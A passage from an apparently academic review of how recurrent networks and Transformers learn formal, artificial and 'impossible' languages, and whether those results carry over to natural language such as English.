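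A linear network whose whole connection matrix depends on the input shared well across lengths, but Mamba shared much less than the LSTM did. The advantage therefore doesn't extend to every design with a recurrent state.

### Do the results carry over to natural language?

Recurrent networks do better than Transformers on formal languages but not on English, and Butoi and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Formal languages have tiny vocabularies and exact rules, and their test strings are much longer than sentences. English has many partial cues to the right answer, so a network can predict it well without learning exact rules.

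*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019) argues that failure to learn a pattern from artificial data is more informative than success. If a design can't learn the pattern from plenty of artificial data, there is reason to doubt that it will learn it from natural text. A design that succeeds may still fail on natural text, where sentences that separate competing rules may be rare. But the hand-built LSTM shows that a failure can come from the training objective, so failures need controls before they count against a design.

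White and Cotterell defend artificial languages as a way to gain control by giving up realism. Natural languages differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one property, while a small artificial grammar supports a causal claim and can be extended later. Ravfogel and colleagues' altered English is a compromise between natural and artificial languages. *Pretraining with Artificial Language* (2022) notes that altering a natural language works only for properties that are easy to edit, and recommends designing languages from scratch and testing what transfers to natural text.

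*Injecting structural hints* (2023) trained Transformers on artificial languages before natural ones and found that the artificial language's structure affected later learning. Nested pairs of symbols helped much more than simple regular patterns, and pairs that could cross each other helped even more. The benefit for grammar may be small, since training on bracket strings first changed BLiMP scores by less than a point in the 2026 experiment described earlier. Both experiments used Transformers, so they don't show what recurrent networks would carry over from artificial languages to natural ones.

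A related dispute concerns "impossible" languages, such as English with its words shuffled or reversed. Julie Kallini and co-authors reported in 2024 that GPT-2 models learn English more efficiently than these altered versions. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) argues that such comparisons can reveal the biases that support language learning. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies that the models learned several of the altered versions almost as easily as English, and that the hardest ones were hard because they were more complex or random. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that the method fails to generalise across languages, because each language's learning curve resembled those of its altered versions.

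*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) suggests studying the pattern of models' successes and failures instead of asking whether they can learn impossible languages. For recurrent networks, there is still little evidence about this pattern. LSTMs had nearly the same perplexity across word orders, but they made more agreement errors when an object came between the subject and the verb.
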